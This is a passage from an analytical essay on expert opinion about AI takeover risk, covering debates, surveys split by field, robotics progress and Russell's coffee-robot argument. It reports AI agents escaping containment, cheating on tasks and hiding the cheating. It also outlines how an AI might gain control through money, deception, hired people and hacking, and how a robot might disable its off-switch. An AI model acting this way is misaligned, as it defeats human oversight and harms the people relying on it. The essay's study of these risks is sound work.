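### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, two of deep learning's three Turing Award winners debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, in front of a full concert hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in favour, with LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against; none of the four was a roboticist.

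Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. By the end, Munk Debates reported, only 3 percent had changed their opinions, and the shift was towards the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell. They could claim to have won on persuasion, but if everyone who switched moved their way, the audience still supported the resolution by about 64 to 36.

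The vote is some evidence that the arguments alone seldom change minds. Hinton and Bengio had both known those arguments for years, and changed their minds only when they saw what the new models could do. The vote doesn't measure expert opinion, though, because the audience had bought tickets to an evening about existential threats.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2026

By 2026 Bengio was relying more on reported incidents and less on forecasts. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that September, he said that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted against their instructions. He said they had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. That month he also said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to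 BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

These incidents are most relevant to the second factor in a takeover estimate. The agents broke out and hid what they were doing because it helped them finish a task, not because they sought power for its own sake. The argument from instrumental incentives predicts this behavior. The incidents are less informative about the third factor, because people discovered what the agents had done.

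In October, Hinton and Bengio joined more than 400 other scientists in signing an open letter that called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories also wanted developers to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). These proposals were more definite than Hinton's position in 2023, when he told his audience that he had no simple solution. The journalist Wright (2026), who first interviewed Hinton in 1983, remembers him as an ebullient advocate of an unfashionable research programme. Wright now describes him as a "somber sage" who has some hope for humanity, provided that people take the prospect of catastrophe seriously.

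On 8 October, Bengio (2026) went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asking the researchers he had trained to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink". He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes came second to preparing the next model for release. He rejected the companies' usual defence, that a rival or China would otherwise get there first. He also criticised himself more harshly than he had in 2023, writing that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" and believed whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved.

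He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who thought disaster quite possible but kept working. Bengio confessed that he had avoided believing in the danger, whereas these staff believed in it and stayed, much as Hinton had continued in 2015 because he found discovery too sweet to give up. A researcher's job therefore doesn't reliably show what they think about takeover.

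Bengio had an interest in the outcome, since he invited readers to join the small community around LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He acknowledged that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most cautious employees leave, less cautious ones will make the decisions. His advice is therefore good only if the insiders' safety work reduces the danger less than their presence increases it by speeding up the race. He still held his position on 24 November, when he warned in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that society was not ready for what was coming.

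## What surveys show when answers are split by field

Journalists and debate organisers look for people with strong opinions, so Brooks, Hinton and LeCun may not be typical of their fields. Surveys also include researchers who are rarely quoted. The most direct comparison of roboticists with other AI researchers found hardly any difference, but it covered only the arrival of human-level machines, not takeover. The surveys that cover danger include very few roboticists.

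### Walsh's survey of roboticists

Toby Walsh made this comparison in a survey he ran over two weeks in early 2017, a year after arguing that an intelligence explosion might never happen. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports replies from three groups. The first was 101 roboticists, who were either authors at a leading robotics conference or Fellows of the field's main professional society. The second was 200 authors at two general AI conferences. The third was 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, who took part at his invitation.

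Respondents first marked which of 70 occupations they thought automation put at risk within two decades. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Walsh defined HLMI as matching people in most professions rather than all.

| | Roboticists | AI researchers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
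| 10 percent chance of HLMI (median) | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50 percent chance of HLMI (median) | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90 percent chance of HLMI (median) | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The roboticists named about two fewer occupations than the AI researchers. The p-value for this gap was 0.096, meaning that if the two fields held identical views, chance in who replied would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The views may still have differed, since Walsh's figures suggest that the true difference lies somewhere between roboticists naming 4.6 fewer occupations and naming 0.4 more. But even a gap of 4.6 would be smaller than the 5.4 gap between the AI researchers and the readers.

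The two groups also gave similar dates. The roboticists' median date for an even chance of HLMI was four years later than the AI researchers', but their median date for a 10 percent chance was two years earlier. Brooks's estimate of "centuries" was far from the typical view in his field, where the median respondent gave HLMI an even chance within 48 years.

These dates are approximate. Respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options, so 2061 and 2065 both fall in the same 25-year gap. The dates beyond 2100 are even less precise, because the only later options were "after 2100" and "never". AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, a summary by a research group that runs its own surveys of AI researchers, adds that the results on occupations cover only 473 of the 548 readers, for reasons that are unclear.

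A bigger problem is that Walsh compared roboticists with AI researchers in general, and deep learning specialists might have answered differently. The AI researchers came from two conferences that cover the whole of AI, one of which took place in 2011, before deep learning's breakthrough.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates asked more directly about the arguments for takeover risk in interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. Gates explained the alignment problem and the argument from instrumental incentives, and asked whether each seemed valid. Both arguments concern the second factor in a takeover estimate.

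The analysis assigned people to fields in two ways, first by how they described their own work and then by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. The choice makes a large difference:

| Basis for the field | Field | People | Called the alignment argument valid | Called the incentives argument valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own description | Robotics | 5 | 80% | 40% |
| Own description | Deep learning | about 10 | 45% | 60% |
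| Online profile | Robotics | 8 | 62% | 50% |
| Online profile | Deep learning | about 25 | 65% | 68% |

Self-described roboticists were much more sympathetic to the alignment argument than deep learning researchers were, the opposite of what the common explanation predicts. Among reinforcement learning researchers, 69 percent were sympathetic too, compared with 38 percent in computer vision and 43 percent in language. But the gap between robotics and deep learning disappears when researchers are sorted into fields by their online profiles instead of their own descriptions. Deep learning researchers were more sympathetic than roboticists to the incentives argument with both ways of sorting.

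The samples are too small to be conclusive. The 80 percent figure represents four of five people, and would have been 60 percent if one of those four had answered differently. Even if field made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 80 and 45 percent about three times in ten.

The way the interviews were coded makes the results less certain. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as agreeing with it, even if they rejected it at another point. One person did most of the coding and knew who the interviewees were, and nobody checked all of it. The roboticists in the sample had also all either submitted papers to machine learning conferences or been recruited by recommendation, so they probably had more in common with Sergey Levine than with Brooks.

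The reasons people gave may be more informative than the percentages. Those who rejected the incentives argument most often said that designers would not give a machine such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. LeCun, a deep learning researcher, made much the same argument. Seventeen interviewees said they were more worried about misuse.

The only other split by field is even rougher. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* splits the answers to AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Gates assigned the fields by hand, very quickly, and the analysis kept only the first speciality for researchers with several. Its written summary contains no conclusions about fields, only about topics such as career stage and place of education. Gates later looked at both sets of results together and had the impression that reinforcement learning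 researchers were more sympathetic than computer vision researchers, but did not trust most of the comparisons.

### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

Before either of these studies, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts. They asked for dates for HLMI, using the definition that Walsh later borrowed. They also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent between five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results for each group:

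| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50 percent chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The average for all 170 respondents was 18 percent. But 115 of them had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and many of those attendees were already interested in general AI. Among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, the average was about 7 percent.

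Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical groups. That doesn't fit their own account, in which most people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. A simpler explanation is that people who think general AI is achievable and important go to conferences about it.

The groups' estimates for catastrophe differed by a factor of four, even though their median dates for HLMI were within ten years of each other. Two fields can expect HLMI at about the same time and still disagree about the danger, so the close match between the dates given by Walsh's roboticists and AI researchers is weak evidence of their views on takeover.

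Müller and Bostrom also tested an idea close to the common explanation of roboticists' scepticism, that people who believe a body is essential to HLMI would predict later dates because bodies are hard to build. They asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and 35 percent of respondents included "embodied systems", meaning machines that learn and act through a body. Müller and Bostrom found no link between this answer and later predicted dates. However, few of their respondents can have been roboticists, because only six gave engineering other than computer science as their main discipline.

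Some of the strongest sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether non-respondents held different views, the pair pressed 28 of them to take part, but only three agreed.

Their paper also cites a much older poll that used the word "takeover" and found computer scientists divided about it long before deep learning or modern robots existed. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs considered it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

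### The dispute over the AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he had the AAAI put one question to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for researchers who have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. They had to say when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

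| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5 percent of the Fellows seemed to agree with him.

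Stuart Russell, one of the Fellows surveyed, objected. He had answered "more than 25 years," yet he was already among the best-known people warning about the danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about a threat. They argued that nobody would ignore a climate catastrophe just because it was more than 25 years away, and that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

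They also cited Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from 29 people and "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment. The same group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of only 8 percent.

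Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because a date is only the first factor in an estimate of takeover risk. Etzioni had a good reason to want a different sample, but his question could not support his headline. In a short response, he apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about AI risk need data, and said time would settle the remaining differences.

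The poll also doesn't show the disagreement between the people in this debate. According to Walsh, Brooks and Hinton both replied. Both had publicly put human-level AI well over 25 years away, so if their answers matched their public statements, they gave the same answer as Russell.

### The Expert Surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has repeated nearly the same questions over several years in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It emails people who recently published at leading conferences, which were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than Müller, Bostrom and Walsh did. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

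| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The 2016 reply figures come from Slate Star Codex, a blog that covered that survey. Most of the other figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT appeared. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", stayed at 5 percent throughout.

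AI Impacts asks respondents to judge the effects of HLMI on the assumption that it will exist at some point. Their answers therefore leave out the first factor, timing, and there is no reason for them to rise when HLMI seems closer. A steady 5 percent suggests that the typical respondent's view of what would happen after HLMI arrived did not change much. That person could still have come to expect the danger a decade sooner, so researchers may have become more worried even though the figure stayed the same.

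Answers also became somewhat more optimistic between 2022 and 2023, though the median doesn't show it. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. In 2022, a quarter of respondents had put it at zero. So Hinton and Bengio's public alarm in spring 2023 didn't reflect a general rise in pessimism among machine learning researchers.

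Other questions in the series relate to the second factor. In 2023 AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one by 2043. The median respondent gave at least an even chance to every trait except taking actions to gain power, which matters most for takeover.

AI Impacts also showed respondents a summary of Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. In 2022, only 18 percent said it did not point to a real or important problem. But 40 percent thought working on the problem was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 27 percent thought it was more valuable. Many machine learning researchers thus accepted the argument of Russell, a classical AI researcher, but shared Andrew Ng's doubts about working on the problem yet.

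The survey answers are better evidence of what researchers believed than of what will happen. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, but AI systems solved such problems within three years of the survey.

Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster, so committed activists did not produce that figure. But "5 percent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" when it comes from someone who has hardly considered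 the question.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and described the results in the FAQ as "coming soon".

### Differences within the Expert Surveys

AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but Grace and colleagues don't report the forecasts by area. They do compare people by conference, region, type of employer, seniority and how much they had thought about the subject.

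The comparison by conference comes closest to a comparison by field. AAAI and IJCAI, two of the venues added in 2023, have long traditions in planning and reasoning, whereas NeurIPS and ICML have traditionally focused on machine learning. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the added venues gave dates for HLMI that differed by about three months. This is weak evidence that classical AI researchers and deep learning researchers agreed about timing, because the added venues also included two devoted to machine learning, and by 2023 many people at AAAI and IJCAI were working on it too.

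Answers differed more by how much thought people had given to the subject. Those who had thought a lot about it gave a median probability of 9 percent for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. The arguments might persuade people who study them, but it is equally possible that people who are already worried spend more time thinking about the subject. The same problem affects Field's findings about familiarity with safety ideas.

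Differences between smaller groups can reverse from one survey to the next. In the rough analysis of the 2022 data, researchers who took their first degree in North America were more pessimistic than those who took it in Asia. In 2023, the median answer to a question about extinction was 10 percent for those educated in Asia and 5 percent for those educated in North America. If a difference based on hundreds of people can reverse, the one between five roboticists and ten deep learning researchers deserves very little weight.

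### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in wording can shift the answers by more than any difference these surveys have found between fields. AI Impacts asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and asked others how likely it was by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first version put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while answers to the second implied 34 years. The roboticists and AI researchers in Walsh's survey differed by only four years.

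Asking about jobs instead of tasks had a larger effect. AI Impacts asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task, although the two questions are nearly the same. This group had first considered specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

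Wording affects answers about danger too. AI Impacts reported that in 2022, one group of respondents gave a median of 5 percent for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, gave 10 percent. The second possibility is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The groups contained different people, with only about 150 in each, so chance may explain some of the gap. But the question about control again drew higher answers in 2023, when each group had several hundred people. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

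That question about control is also the closest these surveys come to asking about takeover. "Extremely bad" outcomes could also come from misuse.

How a question is asked can greatly change the answers of people outside AI research. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of very unlikely events gave far lower figures, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so they may be less easily swayed, but the difference between 5 and 10 percent is still too small to read much into.

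In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked people who publish on computational linguistics, the field that studies language with computers, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed, but someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could answer either way, depending on what they count as plausible. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. The result does at least show that a substantial minority of language researchers took the possibility seriously before ChatGPT was released.

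When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in 2024, only 3 percent of the 4,260 who replied named existential risk as their greatest worry. This doesn't contradict the Expert Surveys, because a researcher might give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which seems almost certain. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario listed.

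AI Impacts criticises the University College London survey for its 4 percent response rate and because the researchers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own rival survey, but a low response rate does leave more room for bias.

### Why roboticists are missing

Most of these samples leave out roboticists because of how the organisers recruited respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues drew on four subject categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and none of the four was robotics. None of the six venues in AI Impacts' 2023 survey specialises in robotics either, and Gates recruited from two of the same conferences. A roboticist who trains neural networks may well publish at NeurIPS, but one who designs legs or grippers usually has no reason to. These surveys therefore tend to reach the roboticists whose work most resembles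 deep learning, which would make the two fields look more alike than they are.

The 39 tasks AI Impacts asks about include some for robots, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running a five-kilometre race through city streets on two legs. In 2023, respondents gave laundry folding at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. But most respondents were machine learning researchers, and it would be useful to know whether people who build robots agreed.

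A proper comparison would require asking authors from robotics and machine learning conferences the same question about loss of control, and surveying far more roboticists than anyone has so far. Suppose 40 percent of machine learning researchers and 30 percent of roboticists would give takeover at least a 10 percent chance. A survey would need about 350 replies from each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At AI Impacts' 2023 response rate, that means writing to more than 2,300 roboticists.

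## Does a takeover need robot bodies or human-like intentions?

Surveys have reached too few roboticists to show what most of them think about takeover, but Brooks and others have published their arguments. These rest on two premises, both of which Hinton and Russell reject. The first is that a machine can't control people unless it can act skilfully in the physical world. The second is that it won't try to control them unless it has something like a human drive for power.

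### Acting through other people's hands

Brooks's 2014 list of what a malevolent AI would need included hands or other tools dexterous enough to outmanoeuvre people. This is intuitive, since a program can't lock a door, guard a building or stop somebody from pulling out a plug unless it controls a machine that can. The robots Brooks knew best could do very little.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) returns to a distinction he drew in 1991 between situated and embodied machines. A machine is situated if events around it directly influence what it does. It is embodied if it has a body and senses the physical results of its own actions. A program that calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A robot face that chats with people and responds to how they talk is situated but hardly embodied, because it never pushes or lifts anything. The wheeled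 warehouse robots made by his company, Robust.AI, are both. Brooks doesn't classify software agents, but one that reads incoming email and pays invoices looks situated, because the email changes what it does. In these terms, the premise is that a takeover requires embodiment, and the usual reply is that being situated is enough.

People already run much of the economy by sending messages and moving money. A system that did both well could earn or steal funds, hire people, and persuade others to help it for nothing, as Hinton expects. Presidents and chief executives hold power even though they rely on other people for nearly all physical work. Breaking into computers would also help such a system, and AI systems have found serious security flaws in code, according to the latest AI100 report, as cited in Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*.

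Brooks's account of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, supports both sides. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked one junction after another. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks takes this as evidence of how much human help the cars need, and he is right. It also shows that a business can cheaply hire people for physical work its machines can't do. A program with a bank account might do the same, although it would need to hide its purpose and Waymo does not.

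The roboticists have a good answer, which is that AI depends on people to maintain the power stations, chip factories and supply chains that provide its electricity and chips. A system that killed or drove away those people would soon stop running, because robots are nowhere near taking over their work. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid robots could not recharge themselves or get up after a fall, and that their batteries lasted minutes. Yann Riviere, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, also points out that eliminating seven million manual jobs would take "a lot of robots".

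This is a strong argument against sudden extinction, at least by a system that tries to keep itself running, but a weaker one against takeover, which requires only lasting control. People could run the power stations for it because they were well paid, deceived or frightened. They could refuse to work, but only if they understood whom they were working for and enough of them stopped at once. The system could also wait, and use the time to get better robots built. Poor robots therefore give people leverage they would otherwise lack, which lowers the third factor in a takeover estimate, the chance of success, but not to zero.

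Forecasters mostly don't expect AI disasters to come from robots. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, with military systems next. These forecasts provide little evidence about takeover because they concern accidents and attacks.

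The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 1 percent by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. But the rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both physical and cognitive tasks, so these estimates can't be used to tell how much of the extra danger depends on robot bodies.

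### Brooks's predictions against the record

If the state of robotics limits what AI can do to people, it matters how fast robots are improving. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Few people in this debate have made testable predictions in such detail. The table lists his main predictions about robots and AI and how they stood in his January and summer 2026 reviews.

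| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Slow progress |
| A laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| Robots on sale give elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Robots in use carry parcels from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
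| The popular press reports that the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Deep learning still dominates AI |
| AI has an agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repeating itself | Laboratory 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

Brooks concluded in January that his predictions had held up well and that he had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. This is a fair assessment of his predictions about robots. In the summer he declared the predictions about elderly care and parcels correct 18 months early, because he saw no chance of either product arriving by 2028.

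However, most of his dates are the earliest at which something could happen, so slow progress can't prove them wrong. Predicting "not before 2100" for every item would also have produced no errors so far. Predictions that faster progress could have disproved are a better test, and one of those now looks doubtful. He said that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's customers in San Francisco already summon its cars much as they would an Uber.

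Brooks gives driverless taxis as an example of what he calls "hemming and hawing", where something looks like what he said would take longer but isn't what its promoters had promised. He argues that they promised a car that drives itself, while Waymo relies on people who intervene remotely. The December power cut supports him. Still, a forecaster who decides afterwards what counts has an advantage, and a stricter judge would probably mark this prediction as too pessimistic. To his credit, he also made one of his predictions easier to disprove by counting Waymo's remotely assisted service as driverless. That prediction, that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, still seems safe, since the company planned to reach only ten cities in 2026.

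His score on AI software is too generous. He had predicted that the next big thing would be "beyond deep learning" and that researchers had already published papers on it. He was right about the second part, because the paper that introduced the design behind language models appeared in June 2017. But language models are deep learning, the technology he expected to stall, and in 2023 it became far more powerful. In the same January review, Brooks describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers, and admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs".

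He may be too hard on himself over the conversational agent, which he marks as a failure because a language model has no updatable memory beyond the text it is processing. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its users between conversations, which a more lenient judge might accept as long-term context. In both cases he gives language models less credit than their performance justifies.

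### Robots and software agents in 2026

Brooks is not a neutral judge of robots either. He is a party to the argument, and his company sells wheeled robots while rivals raise billions for humanoid ones. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) offers a separate check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated what the best autonomous robot of any shape could do on 14 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks |
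|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater navigation |
| Limited real-world trials | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
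| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Eleven of these tasks involve handling objects, and only warehouse picking has reached commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan arm can take a bag of sweets from a shelf without crushing it, at close to human speed, but it works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it gets stuck. Moving around is easier than handling things because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but the same error would make it miss a glass. Driverless taxis, the one area where technology arguably arrived earlier than Brooks predicted, are also a navigation task.

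Epoch AI's findings on robot hands agree with his. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, which took it about five times as long as it would take a person. Its success rate averaged around 52 percent across a set of similarly difficult tasks.

The evidence on homes is more mixed. The same company trained a robot on data from about 104 homes, and it then tidied bedrooms and made beds in homes it had not seen, though it often failed at the first attempt. Robots from another company, DYNA Robotics, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. Neither result meets Brooks's test for a home robot, which includes steps and clutter, but both count against his broader claims. He wrote in January that learning methods had "failed to accelerate performance" in robot hands, and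 that humanoid robots had not been shown doing practical work. But Epoch AI found that every leading company attempting the hardest tasks now starts from a large model trained on broad data, and that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs. CATL reports 99 percent reliability at human speed.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to film, so Epoch AI doesn't assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless somebody has shown it doing so. Nobody had shown this for most of the tasks. Robots had the same brittleness eleven years earlier, when a slightly longer drill bit caused trouble for the winners of the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

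Later reports from 2026 give a similar picture. In August a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than any human has, and then crashed. Parekh (2026), describing the race in *AI*, thought fine handling remained the hard part. The same month, speakers at the World Robot Conference in Beijing said AI for physical machines was at least five years behind language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). They blamed scarce data, small models and incompatible technical systems. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also lists cost, energy use and safety as obstacles for humanoids.

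In early December, a compressed version of one of Physical Intelligence's models scored 30.8 percent on MolmoSpaces, a benchmark for robot models, while the original scored 20.5 percent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported these scores and also reported that the humanoid robot Digit was about to begin a trial inspecting US Air Force aircraft.

Software agents have improved much faster than robots. Their accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025, compared with 72.35 percent for humans, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

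The evaluation group METR measures something closer to independent work. It estimates the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. On 20 April 2026 the best result was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the year-end forecast.

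The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only "non-physical" work, at which a system must outperform nearly all professionals. HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys also includes physical work. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. A roboticist could accept that forecast and still expect people to be doing physical jobs such as plumbing in 2060.

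Building robots that can use their hands, work in homes and climb stairs turned out to be as hard as Brooks said, and harder than Hans Moravec hoped. But roboticists were wrong to assume that other abilities would have to wait for these. Brooks expected a machine to need a direct understanding of the physical world before it could do much that mattered, yet models learned to write software and find security flaws while robots were still struggling with keys. The case against takeover now depends more heavily on the premise that control requires bodies, because it can no longer rely on the claim that machines can't do difficult intellectual work.

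In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks still forecast that robots' usable dexterity would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". More surprisingly, he also predicted that companies would surround language models with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", and that the arms races would be over these mechanisms. He is worried about invented facts and foolish mistakes, not about a model trying to escape. But he now agrees with people who fear takeover that developers shouldn't release these systems without something to contain them.

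### Russell's coffee robot

The other premise is about motive. In a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, two traits that evolution happened to combine in humans. Our ancestors lived in groups where high rank helped them survive and have children, so we inherited both. LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence alone does not produce that wish. Machines never went through natural selection, so they saw no reason to expect a survival instinct in machines unless engineers put one there.

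LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and Russell replied with an example in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, emotion or survival instinct to reach this conclusion, and he considered it simple mathematics. Bengio, who then still thought human-level AI was far off, asked LeCun to respond.

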